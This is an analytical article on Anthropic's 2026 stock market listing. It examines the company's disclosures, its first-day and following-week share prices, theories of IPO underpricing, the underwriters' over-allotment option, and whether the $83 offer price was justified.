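
### Did the accounts flatter Anthropic or hide anything?

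Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its slower third quarter by leaving it out of the October filing. Mowshowitz replied that the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended, which was too little time to prepare full accounts to the standard of an S-1. He correctly predicted that the accounts would appear in an amendment.

Anthropic stated in its October filing that third-quarter revenue was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, which was enough for Cape Fear Advisors to calculate the figure to within $14 million. The critics have a stronger case when they object that some investors were told first. On 14 October Anthropic told prospective investors that revenue had grown 45% to $16.8 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg. Other people had to rely on press reports until November, although that was still more than two weeks before anyone could buy the shares.

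A second complaint is that Anthropic includes the cloud platforms' share of sales in its revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented figure), Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses rather than $80 of revenue. If the platforms did keep 20%, this would have added about $1.6 billion to first-half revenue. The method makes Anthropic look larger when its revenue is compared with that of a company that counts only its own share. It doesn't change profit, so it makes the profit margin look smaller. Accounting rules require this method when the seller controls the service until the customer receives it, and Anthropic disclosed that it used the method.

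The adjusted third-quarter margin, 15%, is higher because it leaves out both the donation charges and stock pay. Leaving out the donation charges is reasonable for judging the underlying business in that quarter, but stock is a regular part of staff pay at Anthropic, and issuing it dilutes the other shareholders. If stock pay is counted as a cost and the donation charges are still left out, the margin falls to about 8%.

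Anthropic blacked out large parts of its contracts with suppliers, including chip prices and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding, as Rijo reported. Securities rules let companies withhold confidential details they consider immaterial. Without the prices, investors cannot tell how much more Anthropic paid for its $5.0 billion of short-term computing than it would have paid under long contracts, or how much its margins should improve when it no longer needs that computing.

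## Why did the shares jump on the first day?

Anthropic's shares rose on 19 November because investors wanted far more of them at $83 than the underwriters had to sell. They closed 17% above the offer price, a gain close to the average for a US IPO. That gain went to investors who had received shares the night before. Those who bought in the opening auction paid $111.50 and were down 13% by the close. At the closing price, the IPO would have raised about $16 billion more, although Anthropic probably could not have sold all the shares at that price.

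### The first day's trading

The opening auction set a price of $111.50, and trading began shortly before noon in New York. EconoTimes reported that about $15 billion worth of shares changed hands in the first minute, roughly twice as much as at SpaceX's debut. At the opening price, that is about 135 million shares, or 12% of those in the IPO.

The price briefly went higher, then fell to about $97 within half an hour. CFi.CN gives the day's high and low.

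| Point on 19 November | Price | Compared with the offer price | Result by the close for someone who paid that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, set the evening before | $83.00 | – | Up 17% |
| Opening auction | $111.50 | Up 34% | Down 13% |
| High | $115.10 | Up 39% | Down 16% |
| Low | Just under $92.80 | Up 12% | Up 5% |
| Close | $97.17 | Up 17% | – |

(Some reports give the high as $114.99.) Headlines about a 17% jump describe only the investors who had received shares at the offer price.

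Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion at the opening price and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same closing price, but that figure, unlike the other two, is not fully diluted.

The rest of the market fell that day. The Nasdaq Composite was up more than 1% at one point, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, credited the listing with lifting it, but it closed down 2.3%. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the S&P 500 lost 2.15% and the Dow Jones 2.28%, and that the main US indexes reached seven-month lows. Measured from the offer price, Anthropic beat the Nasdaq Composite by about 19 percentage points. The falling market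 can explain only a small part of Anthropic's 13% drop from the open.

### Who bought at the open?

Before the listing, Vanda Research, which tracks individual investors' trading, forecast that they would buy $250 million more of Anthropic's stock than they sold on the first day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO could draw record retail buying, Vanda Research says* (2026). That would have been about twice the $118 million record SpaceX had set in June. Vanda based the forecast partly on heavy trading in "perpetual futures" on Anthropic, contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on the share price before the shares began trading.

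The forecast was much too high. Late on Thursday afternoon, Vanda expected net buying by individuals of only $50 million to $60 million, less than for SpaceX or for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which drew $92 million in 2021. Individuals traded Anthropic heavily, but they sold almost as much as they bought.

Individual investors traded about $772 million of the shares that day, according to Vanda, the most for any IPO in its records, which go back to 2012. That total adds their purchases and sales together, though The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) describes it as money that individuals "poured" into the stock. Their net buying was about $55 million, which implies that they bought roughly $415 million of shares and sold roughly $360 million.

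Individual investors traded too little to have set the opening price. Their trading for the whole day came to about 5% of the total amount traded in the first minute. Steven Quirk of Robinhood also said that institutions dominated the day's trading.

Interest also varied a lot among individual investors. *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026) reports that online brokerages in Singapore said Anthropic was their most-traded stock on its debut. But most clients who manage their own accounts at Vanguard, the US fund company, stayed out of the IPO, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026).

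The most likely buyers at the open were institutions that had not received all the shares they wanted. More than 600 had received none, as Economía Digital's *Anthropic se estrena por todo lo alto* (2026) also reported, and many others only part of their order. Investors had ordered nearly $500 billion of stock, and the base offering filled $81 billion. Even if most of the unfilled orders were padding, less than 4% of their value would have been enough to account for all the buying in the first minute.

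### Was 17% unusual?

Since 1980, US IPOs have risen by an average of about 19% on their first day, according to Jay Ritter's statistics. The average was about 7% in the 1980s, about 15% from 1990 to 1998, and about 65% in 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Anthropic's 17% gain was ordinary by these standards, as was SpaceX's 19%.

Very large IPOs are rare, so an average says little about them. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, picked out the six biggest technology IPOs from Facebook's in 2012 up to this year. Their first-day returns varied enormously:

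| Company | Year | First-day return |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2012 | Up 1% |
| Alibaba | 2014 | Up 38% |
| Uber | 2019 | Down 8% |
| Snowflake | 2020 | Up 112% |
| Rivian | 2021 | Up 29% |
| Arm | 2023 | Up 25% |

Four of the six did better than Anthropic. Anthropic was unusual in the amount of money involved, because 17% of such a large offering is a lot.

### Why sell shares for less than they will fetch?

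Companies have sold shares too cheaply in IPOs for decades, on average, and economists have several explanations.

Kevin Rock argued in *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) that ordinary investors need a discount because better-informed investors take the best deals. Suppose a brewery and a dairy each sell shares at $10. Well-informed investors know that the brewery's shares will turn out to be worth $12 and the dairy's $9, so they apply only for the brewery's. Someone who can't tell the two apart applies for 100 shares of each, and gets all 100 of the dairy's but only 25 of the brewery's. She makes $50 on the brewery and loses $100 on the dairy, even though the two stocks rose 5% on average.

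If this keeps happening, she will stop applying for shares, and the banks will lose a customer they need for less popular offerings. If both offerings were priced at $9.60, she would make $60 on one and lose $60 on the other. The shares would therefore have to rise about 9% on average on the first day just for her to break even.

Rock's argument fits Anthropic poorly. Individuals wanted far more shares than they received, so the underwriters didn't need a discount to attract them. The information gap was also fairly small, since Anthropic had published its third-quarter accounts more than two weeks before the sale. But Rock was explaining the average discount over many IPOs, and banks that want individuals to apply for the next offering may still prefer not to disappoint them in this one.

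In *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989), Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt started from banks' need to learn what investors think a stock is worth. A fund manager who thinks a stock is worth $100 has no reason to tell the bank if it will then charge her $100. She would do better to sound doubtful and hope for a low price. To get honest answers, the bank has to reward investors who reveal strong demand, so it gives them more shares and still charges them less than they would have been willing to pay.

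Anthropic's underwriters had this power, and they used it to favor some investors heavily. Fewer than 600 institutions shared about $69 billion of stock. The banks also had a lot to learn from investors, since nobody had tried to sell this much stock in an IPO before. But the banks have not published who received shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rewarded investors for useful information or for being good customers.

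Tully suspected the second motive. He expected the underwriters to earn large commissions later from the clients to whom they had given cheap shares. Their fee gave them little reason to push for a higher price. It was about 0.68% of the money raised, so another $5 a share on the base offering would have brought all the banks together about $33 million, while costing their clients $4.9 billion.

*The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993), by Kathleen Weiss Hanley, supports Benveniste and Spindt's explanation. Hanley found that when orders are strong, banks raise the offer price, but not by enough to match demand. IPOs priced above their original range therefore tend to rise the most once trading starts. Tim Loughran and Jay Ritter later found that from 1990 to 1998, IPOs priced above the range rose 32% on average on their first day, against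 11% for those within it and 4% for those below it.

Anthropic followed the pattern closely. It set the offer price at $83, $9 above the $74 midpoint of its range, and the shares rose another $14.17 by the close. The $9 increase was only about two-fifths of the total rise.

Anthropic's first-day return was only about half the 1990s average for IPOs priced above their range. This may be partly because the company met some of the extra demand by selling more shares. The falling market probably held the price down as well.

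The offer price would adjust only partly whether banks were paying investors for information, favoring their clients, or protecting themselves against a failed offering, so Hanley's pattern doesn't show why banks don't raise it further.

### Why did the price open so high and then fall?

These explanations treat the market price as correct and the offer price as too low. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), Edward Miller gave a reason to doubt the market price. When investors disagree about a company and few shares are available, the most optimistic investors can buy them all. The price then reflects their opinion rather than the average one. Pessimists could push it down by selling short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, but this can be difficult with a new stock.

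Investors disagreed about what Anthropic was worth. In October the research firm New Constructs had said it might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reported. The opening price implied a value 14 times as high. The float was also small, at about 8.4% of the company, and investors who wanted shares in a large company that mainly develops AI models had few alternatives on the stock market. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, although he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI plans its own IPO in 2027.

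Expected purchases by index funds may have made the shares seem scarcer still. These funds must buy a stock once it joins the index they follow, whatever the price. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that they could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to The News International. This must mean 30% of the float (the shares free to trade), since 30% of the whole company would be more than twice the float by then.

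Miller's argument also fits how the price moved. Everyone who bought in the opening auction was willing to pay at least $111.50. Once they had their shares, the next buyers were willing to pay less, and the price fell $14 within half an hour without any important news about the company.

Two things count against this explanation. Anthropic let employees and some others sell up to 315 million shares from the first day, which could have increased the float by more than a quarter. Ritter told Tully that no other IPO had so many shares free of a lock-up from the start, and he thought the extra shares might make early trading smoother. Short selling may also be easier than Miller's argument requires, since Amy Edwards and Hanley found in *Short Selling in Initial Public Offerings* (2010) that it happens on the first day of most IPOs.

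Miller expected prices to fall later, as more shares came onto the market and investors came to agree on their value. Five of Phillips's six companies fit this prediction, though six companies are too few to prove much. Six months later, those five were below their first-day close and had done worse than the S&P 500 over the same period. Only Arm had risen.

Benveniste and Spindt's argument, with Hanley's evidence, best explains why the offer price was below the market price. Miller's argument better explains why the shares opened at $111.50 and did not stay there.

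### Did Anthropic lose $16 billion?

By the usual calculation, the money left on the table was about $16 billion for the shares in the IPO. Anthropic would have received $15.6 billion of it, and its co-founders the other $335 million.

Tully called the amount a record, but it is one only if the private placement is counted. In the base offerings, SpaceX left $14.4 billion on the table and Anthropic left $13.9 billion. (Tully gives $14.3 billion, which does not match the number of shares.) With the over-allotment shares, the totals are about $16.6 billion for SpaceX and $16.0 billion for Anthropic. Adding the private placement brings Anthropic's total to about $20.4 billion.

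There is a good case that this was a real cost. The $15.6 billion would have paid for nearly three months of Anthropic's computing power, which will cost $69.8 billion over the next twelve months. At $97.17 a share, the company could instead have raised as much as it did by issuing about 161 million fewer shares, which would have left existing shareholders with another 1.2% of the company.

The jump wasn't much of a surprise. Investors had ordered several times as many shares as were available, SpaceX's shares had risen 19% in similar circumstances, and early bets on Anthropic's price had implied a 27% gain.

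Tully suggested that a "Dutch auction" would have raised more money. In such an auction, investors state how many shares they want and at what price, and everyone who gets shares pays the lowest successful bid. This would have taken the pricing decision away from the banks, but it might not have prevented the first-day jump. Google used a version of this auction for its IPO in 2004, and its shares still rose 18% on the first day.

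The main counterargument is that $97.17 was the price at which a much smaller number of shares changed hands at the end of the day, not an offer for all 1,127 million. To sell them all at once, Anthropic would have needed to attract less enthusiastic buyers, who would have paid less. The drop in the first half hour showed how quickly the keenest demand ran out. By the following Tuesday the shares were below $83, and anyone still holding them from the IPO had lost money.

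Anthropic also had reasons to leave its new shareholders with a profit. It will probably need to raise more money for its computing contracts, and investors who lost money on the IPO would be less willing to provide it. A fall on the first day could also have worried staff, many of whom hold stock, and customers.

Anthropic has not complained in public, but that is little evidence of how large the cost was. Loughran and Ritter argued in *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002) that founders tend to overlook the loss because it comes with better news. Anthropic's co-founders had been told to expect $70 to $78 a share. They got $83, and the much larger stakes they had kept then rose another 17%.

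The $16 billion is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Anthropic might have been able to set a somewhat higher price. At $90, for example, it would have raised another $7.7 billion, and if the shares had still closed at $97.17, investors who bought at the offer price would have made 8% on the first day. They would also have started losing money sooner when the price fell.

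## Why did the shares fall back the next day and drop below the offer price within a week?

Anthropic's shares fell 9.1% on Friday 20 November, their second day of trading, and closed at $88.30. A worldwide sell-off in AI stocks can explain most of that fall, and perhaps all of it, but not the later drop below the $83 offer price. By the close on Tuesday 24 November, the main US indexes were roughly back to where they had closed on the day of Anthropic's debut, but its shares had lost 16% and stood at $81.91. The most likely explanation is ordinary selling after a first-day jump, when the keenest buyers already had their shares. By 3 December the shares had passed their first-day high.

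### The price record

On Friday the shares fell as low as $83.05, five cents above the offer price, before recovering 6% by the close. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*, and NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) both put the close at $88.30. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, gave $88.91, which was probably a provisional price. Other figures from that hour also changed slightly. For example, Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, had the S&P 500 down 3.59%, but the final figure was 3.7%.

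On Monday the shares slipped to about $87.60, calculated from BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), which reported them down 5.8% at $82.59 early on Tuesday, before the exchange opened. Those were the first reported trades below the $83 offer price. After the opening, the shares fell as low as $75.61, then recovered most of the loss.

The lowest price so far, $73.85, probably came on Wednesday, when the S&P 500 was at one point down 3.2%. The market was closed on Thursday for Thanksgiving, and on Friday 27 November Anthropic's shares rose 11%, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026).

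| Date | Anthropic's close | Anthropic | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 November | $88.30 | −9.1% | −3.7% | −5.3% | −13.8% |
| Monday 23 November | About $87.60 | −0.8% | About +5% | – | Nearly +30% |
| Tuesday 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | About −0.8% | – | – |
| Wednesday 25 November | About $82.80 | About +1% | −0.3% | −0.6% | – |
| Friday 27 November | $91.88 | +11% | +1.6% | +2.3% | +0.8% |

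The S&P 500's moves on Monday and Tuesday are estimated from its level on Tuesday morning. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, rose 4.9% over those two days, based on the closing levels in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

The recovery then sped up. On Monday 30 November the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They closed at $111.78 on 2 December, so investors who had paid $111.50 in the opening auction had recovered their money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a high of $123.18 and a close of $119.68 for 3 December, but the article was published three hours before the market closed, so $119.68 may be a midday price.

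### How much of the fall came from the market?

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% on Friday. If Anthropic's shares would otherwise have moved in line with the index, the market accounts for 5.3 points of their 9.1% fall, or nearly three-fifths.

The market's part in Friday's fall was probably well above the two-fifths that the S&P 500's fall would explain. The main index of chip companies fell 10.7%, and in Tokyo the technology investor SoftBank fell 14.5%, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Anthropic held up rather well next to those, and it has much more in common with them than with General Mills, the maker of Cheerios, which is also in the S&P 500 and whose shares rose 3.7% that day.

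Monday and Tuesday look completely different. Anthropic lost 7.2% over the two days while the Nasdaq Composite gained 4.9%, a gap of 12 points.

Anthropic's shares may swing more than the Nasdaq Composite, which could explain Friday's fall but would make the next two trading days harder to explain. To account for the whole fall, the shares would have to move about 1.7% for every 1% move in the index. At that rate, they should have risen about 8.5% over Monday and Tuesday.

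From Thursday's close to Tuesday's, Anthropic lost 15.7%, while the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.6% and the S&P 500 gained 0.4%. Whatever took the shares below $83 was therefore either particular to Anthropic or affected a much narrower group of companies than the indexes cover. There is some evidence that it affected a narrower group. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were each down about 8% on Tuesday morning, according to *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026).

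### Which explanations fit the dates?

Reports at the time gave several causes. For example, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (Nolan, 2026) cited doubts about technology valuations, trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia and the midterm elections. Some of these were already known when Anthropic sold its shares.

| Event | Date | Anthropic's shares at the time |
|---|---|---|
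| US midterm elections | 3 November | No price range yet |
| Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive | 12 November | On the roadshow at $70 to $78 |
| Anthropic sets its price | 18 November | $83 |
| Report of Apple's plans for an AI agent | 19 November, after the close | $97.17 |
| Report of an SEC inquiry into Nvidia's accounting | 20 November | Closed at $88.30 |
| Nvidia reinstates Huang | 23 November | Closed at about $87.60 |

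The midterm elections may have made investors more nervous in general, but they do not explain why the price fell on 20 November rather than 19 November. Democrats won control of Congress, and several winning candidates had called for slower construction of data centers. Anthropic depends on that construction for its future computing power. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, said a slowdown could limit how fast the company develops (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). But investors had known the election results for more than two weeks when they paid $83, and then $111.50, for the shares.

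Nvidia co-founder Huang resigned after a scandal, and the initial market reaction was fairly mild. The Nasdaq Composite lost 0.91% the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), but still finished the week higher, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*. It fell 10% the following week. Investors could have taken several days to decide that his exit mattered, but Anthropic's order book closed five days after he left, so its buyers also had that time to consider it.

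**Doubts about AI spending** were the most common explanation, and the best supported one for Friday's fall. The sell-off hit AI companies and their suppliers while most stocks outside technology rose. It had also started long before the scandal at Nvidia. The S&P 500 and Nvidia both peaked on 6 October. By 20 November Nvidia had lost 47.5%, and more than half of that loss came before the scandal, judging by NPR's figure for the fall since the scandal.

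Investors also had new reasons for doubt on Friday. Reuters reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting, and another report said Google had cut its plans for Broadcom's AI chips. President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers abroad. Lichtenberg reported that SpaceX had to offer lenders 8.3% interest on a $32 billion debt sale. Interest rates on US government debt fell that day, so lenders seem to have been worried about AI companies rather than about interest rates generally. Their worries matter to Anthropic because several of its suppliers have to borrow to build the capacity it has ordered.

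Anthropic's shares fell before most of the market did. By 7:25 on Friday morning New York time, two hours before the exchange opened, they were down more than 10%, while Nasdaq 100 futures, which are bets on where that index will trade, were down only 1.8%. Few shares trade that early, and quotes vary. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the early fall at 6%. Even so, most of Anthropic's loss came before Wall Street's worst selling. Asian markets had already fallen heavily overnight, which could have affected Anthropic first because its price was so unsettled.

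The explanation that best fits the timing is a report that Apple planned its own AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user. Bloomberg linked the report to a drop in Anthropic's shares after Thursday's close. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so a consumer product from Apple would not obviously take much of its revenue. Apple's plans might explain the first few percent of the fall, but they would not explain why the shares kept falling on Tuesday, five days later.

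Ordinary selling may have contributed to the fall. Investors who received shares at $83 had gained 17% overnight, and some of them had probably never planned to keep the shares for long. Current and former employees could also sell some of theirs. Tejal Patel of the SOC Investment Group, an adviser to pension funds, told Reuters that a fall after a high-profile listing was normal. Facebook and Uber both lost about 11% on their second day of trading.

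Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that Anthropic would stay weak even while other AI stocks recovered, as it did on Monday and Tuesday. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that the cause of Tuesday's fall was not immediately clear, as one would expect if no important news was behind it. However, this explanation can fit almost any fall after an IPO. Testing it would require knowing who sold, which neither the exchange nor the banks have published.

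This argument has two versions. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management thought $83 had been too high and that the market was now finding the "real" price. Alternatively, many holders may have wanted to sell in the same few days, and the price recovered when they had finished. The return to more than $110 by 2 December is only modest evidence for temporary selling, because there was other news by then. Index funds were preparing to buy, investors expected Anthropic to announce a discovery about encryption, and on 30 November the company said it would delay training its next model.

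### Why did Anthropic miss Monday's rally?

On Monday 23 November Nvidia brought Huang back, and its shares rose nearly 30%. The US market had its best day since April 2025, but Anthropic's shares fell slightly.

Part of the contrast arises because the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite give more weight to large companies, and Nvidia is one of the largest. Its market value had fallen by more than $2.5 trillion since October, to roughly $2.8 trillion, so a 30% rise added about $800 billion. The index gains therefore overstate how well a typical AI company did. But the rally was broad, and Anthropic's shares did not rise with it.

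Huang's return may have mattered less to Anthropic than to other companies. Nvidia invests in many of the businesses that buy its chips, and Bloomberg reported that investors had worried for weeks about whether it would keep supporting the industry without him. Anthropic had already received its $10 billion from Nvidia on Friday.

Anthropic's shares also had smaller losses to recover. The stocks that rise most when a fear passes are often those that fell most because of it. Nvidia had almost halved in six weeks, whereas Anthropic's offer price was set near the bottom of the sell-off, and its shares were still 6% above that price on Friday evening.

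The technology analyst Dan Ives offered a third explanation: "Anthropic remains bumpy as investors add risk to other names." A fund that limits its holdings in AI companies might have sold Anthropic to buy Nvidia while it was cheap. The reverse seemed to happen the following Friday, when Anthropic rose 11% and Nvidia 0.8%. But AI stocks in general fell on Tuesday and Wednesday, so money moving between the two cannot be the whole explanation.

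### Why can't a few days of prices settle the question?

Economists usually test explanations like these with an event study. They use several months of past prices to estimate how closely a stock follows the market and how much it tends to move for no obvious reason, then judge whether its move on the day of some news was too large to be chance. This method could not be used for Anthropic's fall on 20 November because the stock had only one day of past prices.

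Later prices suggest that large moves are common for Anthropic's shares. Over the six trading days from 20 to 30 November, they rose or fell by an average of more than 7% a day. With swings that large, the gap of about 4 percentage points between Anthropic and the Nasdaq Composite on Friday could easily be chance. The 12-point gap over Monday and Tuesday is less likely to be chance, but it is a single observation.

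The events also overlapped. Between Thursday's close and Friday's, investors learned of Apple's plans, the SEC inquiry, Google's reported cuts, Trump's threat and SpaceX's borrowing costs, while Asian markets fell sharply. With so many possible causes and only a few days of prices, several quite different combinations of them would fit equally well.

The listing may itself have contributed to the sell-off in AI stocks that people used to explain Anthropic's fall. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at the insurer Nationwide, argued that Anthropic's slide from its opening price had dragged down other AI stocks. Investors also had to find $93.5 billion for the IPO, and some may have sold other technology shares to pay for it. AI stocks had been falling for weeks before the IPO, so it cannot have started the decline, but it may have made that week's losses worse.

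### How can banks support a new stock?

The over-allotment option lets the underwriters of an IPO support the price if it falls. Anthropic's banks agreed to buy 980 million shares but sold 1,127 million to investors, all at $83, so they owed investors 147 million shares that they did not yet have.

They could get those shares in two ways. The option let them buy from Anthropic at about $82.44 each, the offer price less their usual discount. They could also buy shares on the exchange, like anyone else. Which was cheaper depended on the market price:

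| Market price | Cost of 147 million shares on the exchange | Cost under the option | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $97.17 (Thursday's close) | $14.28 billion | $12.12 billion | The option, by $2.17 billion |
| $83.05 (Friday's low) | $12.21 billion | $12.12 billion | The option, by $90 million |
| $81.91 (Tuesday's close) | $12.04 billion | $12.12 billion | The exchange, by $78 million |
| $75.61 (Tuesday's low) | $11.11 billion | $12.12 billion | The exchange, by $1.00 billion |

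When the price is above the offer price, the banks use the option, and the company sells more shares. When it drops below the offer price, the banks make money by buying shares on the exchange instead, which helps to hold the price up. If they had bought all 147 million shares at an average of $80, for example, they would have kept the $3 difference from the $83 that investors had paid, or $441 million. Anthropic would have received about $12.1 billion less than if the banks had used the full option, and would have had 147 million fewer shares outstanding.

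The banks could have waited, but they used the whole option almost at once. Anthropic announced this at 7:41 on Friday morning in New York, before the exchange opened. The banks no longer owed those 147 million shares, so they did not need to buy any of them when the price fell below $83 four days later.

In hindsight, waiting would have earned the banks more and been better for anyone hoping for support at $83. But on Thursday evening the shares were 17% above the offer price, and investors were due to receive theirs the next day. Without using the option, the banks would probably have had to borrow 147 million shares or ask some clients to wait. Anthropic also had good reason to want the extra $12.1 billion.

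### What support was left near $83?

The shares stopped falling on Friday five cents above the offer price, which looks like deliberate support. Phillips noted that underwriters sometimes buy near the offer price in the first days of trading and that traders treat that price as a floor. The banks could still have bought shares to support the price, but only in ways that were riskier for them.

The banks may have initially sold more than 1,127 million shares. Bankers would call the excess a "naked" short position, because no option covers it and the banks have to buy those shares on the exchange. Banks often take this precaution when they expect a price to weaken. They had less reason to do so here because orders far exceeded supply, and they have not disclosed whether they did.

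The banks could also have supported the price by bidding for shares with their own money, which US rules allow as long as the bids are no higher than the offer price. But a bank that owes no shares has to keep whatever it buys, and it loses money if the price keeps falling. Buying on Friday, in the middle of the worst week for technology stocks in years, would have risked large losses.

A cheaper method is to discourage selling. The lead banks in an IPO can take back part of the fee from any bank whose clients sell their shares straight away. This may slow sales by investors who received shares in the offering, but it doesn't deter employees or people who bought on the exchange from selling.

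Friday's low of $83.05 could have happened without any help from the banks. Many institutions had received few or no shares in the IPO, and this was a second chance to buy at almost the original price. Many investors also place orders at well-known prices, so buy orders could have collected just above $83 without anyone coordinating them.

Whoever the buyers were, there were too few of them on Tuesday, when the price fell below $83 and then dropped another $7. If the option had been left unused, the banks would still have owed 147 million shares, more than the roughly 118 million that EconoTimes counted as traded on 3 December. They could have bought heavily all the way down to $75.61, and would have had a strong financial reason to do so. This might have slowed the fall, but it could not have held the price up for long, because existing holders were free to sell far more shares than the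 banks needed to buy.

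## Was $83 a share a reasonable price?

The offer price of $83 was defensible, but it depended on profits Anthropic has yet to make. It valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the past year. For a buyer to earn 10% a year over five years, Anthropic would have to increase revenue by about 42% a year and keep a quarter of it as profit, assuming investors in 2031 pay 25 times profit for the shares. Most brokers who published a view thought the shares were worth more than $83, while the harshest critics thought they might be worth less than $10.

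### From $83 to $1.5 trillion

Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares after the offering, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, meaning it also includes shares that could still be issued, for a total of about 18 billion. The larger count is better for judging the price because all of those shares would have a claim on future profits.

Investors often judge a price by comparing the company's market value with its yearly sales or profit. If Alder Bakery, worth $5,500 at its first close, sells $2,750 of bread a year and keeps $275 as profit, it trades at 2 times sales and 20 times profit. Investors call these ratios multiples. Anthropic has no yearly profit, so investors mostly use sales, and the multiple depends heavily on which sales figure they choose.

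| Measure of yearly sales | Amount | $1.5 trillion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | About 42 |
| Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2026 | About $52 billion | About 29 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion | About 22 |
| Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 | $136 billion | About 11 |
| Anthropic's projection for 2028 | $190 billion to $200 billion | About 8 |

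The first figure comes from Shao (2026), *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on*. It includes revenue from the last quarter of 2025, which was only about $2 billion. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four leaves out the smaller, earlier quarters, so the multiple falls by almost half.

In August, Wang reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that bankers and investors were valuing the company on its projected 2028 revenue, which was further ahead than usual. They also compared it with three listed companies. The software company Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare both traded at 41.6 times. Anthropic's multiple of 29 looks low beside these, but all three were among the most expensive stocks on the market.

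The price was very high compared with past IPOs. R&D World calculated that Saudi Aramco listed at 4.8 times its yearly sales, Alibaba at 19.8 and Facebook at 28, though SpaceX listed at 94.8. Jay Ritter told Shao that only 14 of the 4,110 IPOs in his study were priced at more than 40 times past-year sales. However, Anthropic had grown twelvefold in a year, which is very rare for a company its size, so past sales are a poorer guide to its value than to most companies'.

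### What would Anthropic have to earn?

One way to test a price without forecasting is to work backwards from it. Suppose an investor buys at $83 and wants to earn 10% a year for five years. Suppose also that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no shares beyond the 18 billion already counted.

1. The company's value must grow from $1.5 trillion to $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $2.4 trillion. That is $134 a share.
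2. If investors are then paying 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic must earn about $97 billion a year after tax.
3. If a quarter of revenue is profit, revenue must be about $387 billion.
4. That is 5.7 times the annualised third-quarter figure of $67.8 billion, which takes growth of about 42% a year.

If investors paid 40 times profit instead, Anthropic would need only $242 billion of revenue, which it could reach by growing 29% a year. The next table varies both the multiple and the profit margin.

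| Price in 2031 | 15% margin | 25% margin | 35% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times profit | 74% | 57% | 47% |
| 25 times profit | 57% | 42% | 32% |
| 40 times profit | 43% | 29% | 21% |

*Revenue growth needed each year for a 10% yearly return from $83.*

The other assumptions matter less. If Anthropic issued 3% more shares every year, the required growth would rise from 42% to about 46%. For an investor who wanted a return of 15% a year, the required growth would be 48%.

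The margin is the most uncertain part. At the US federal tax rate of 21%, a 25% margin after tax requires an operating margin of about 32%. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, and its adjusted margin was only 15%.

The multiple depends on investors' mood as well as on the company. Nvidia's market value fell from about 29 times its past-year operating profit after tax on 6 October to about 15 times on 20 November. If investors valued Anthropic at about 15 times in 2031, someone who bought at $83 would have a small loss even with 42% growth and a 25% margin.

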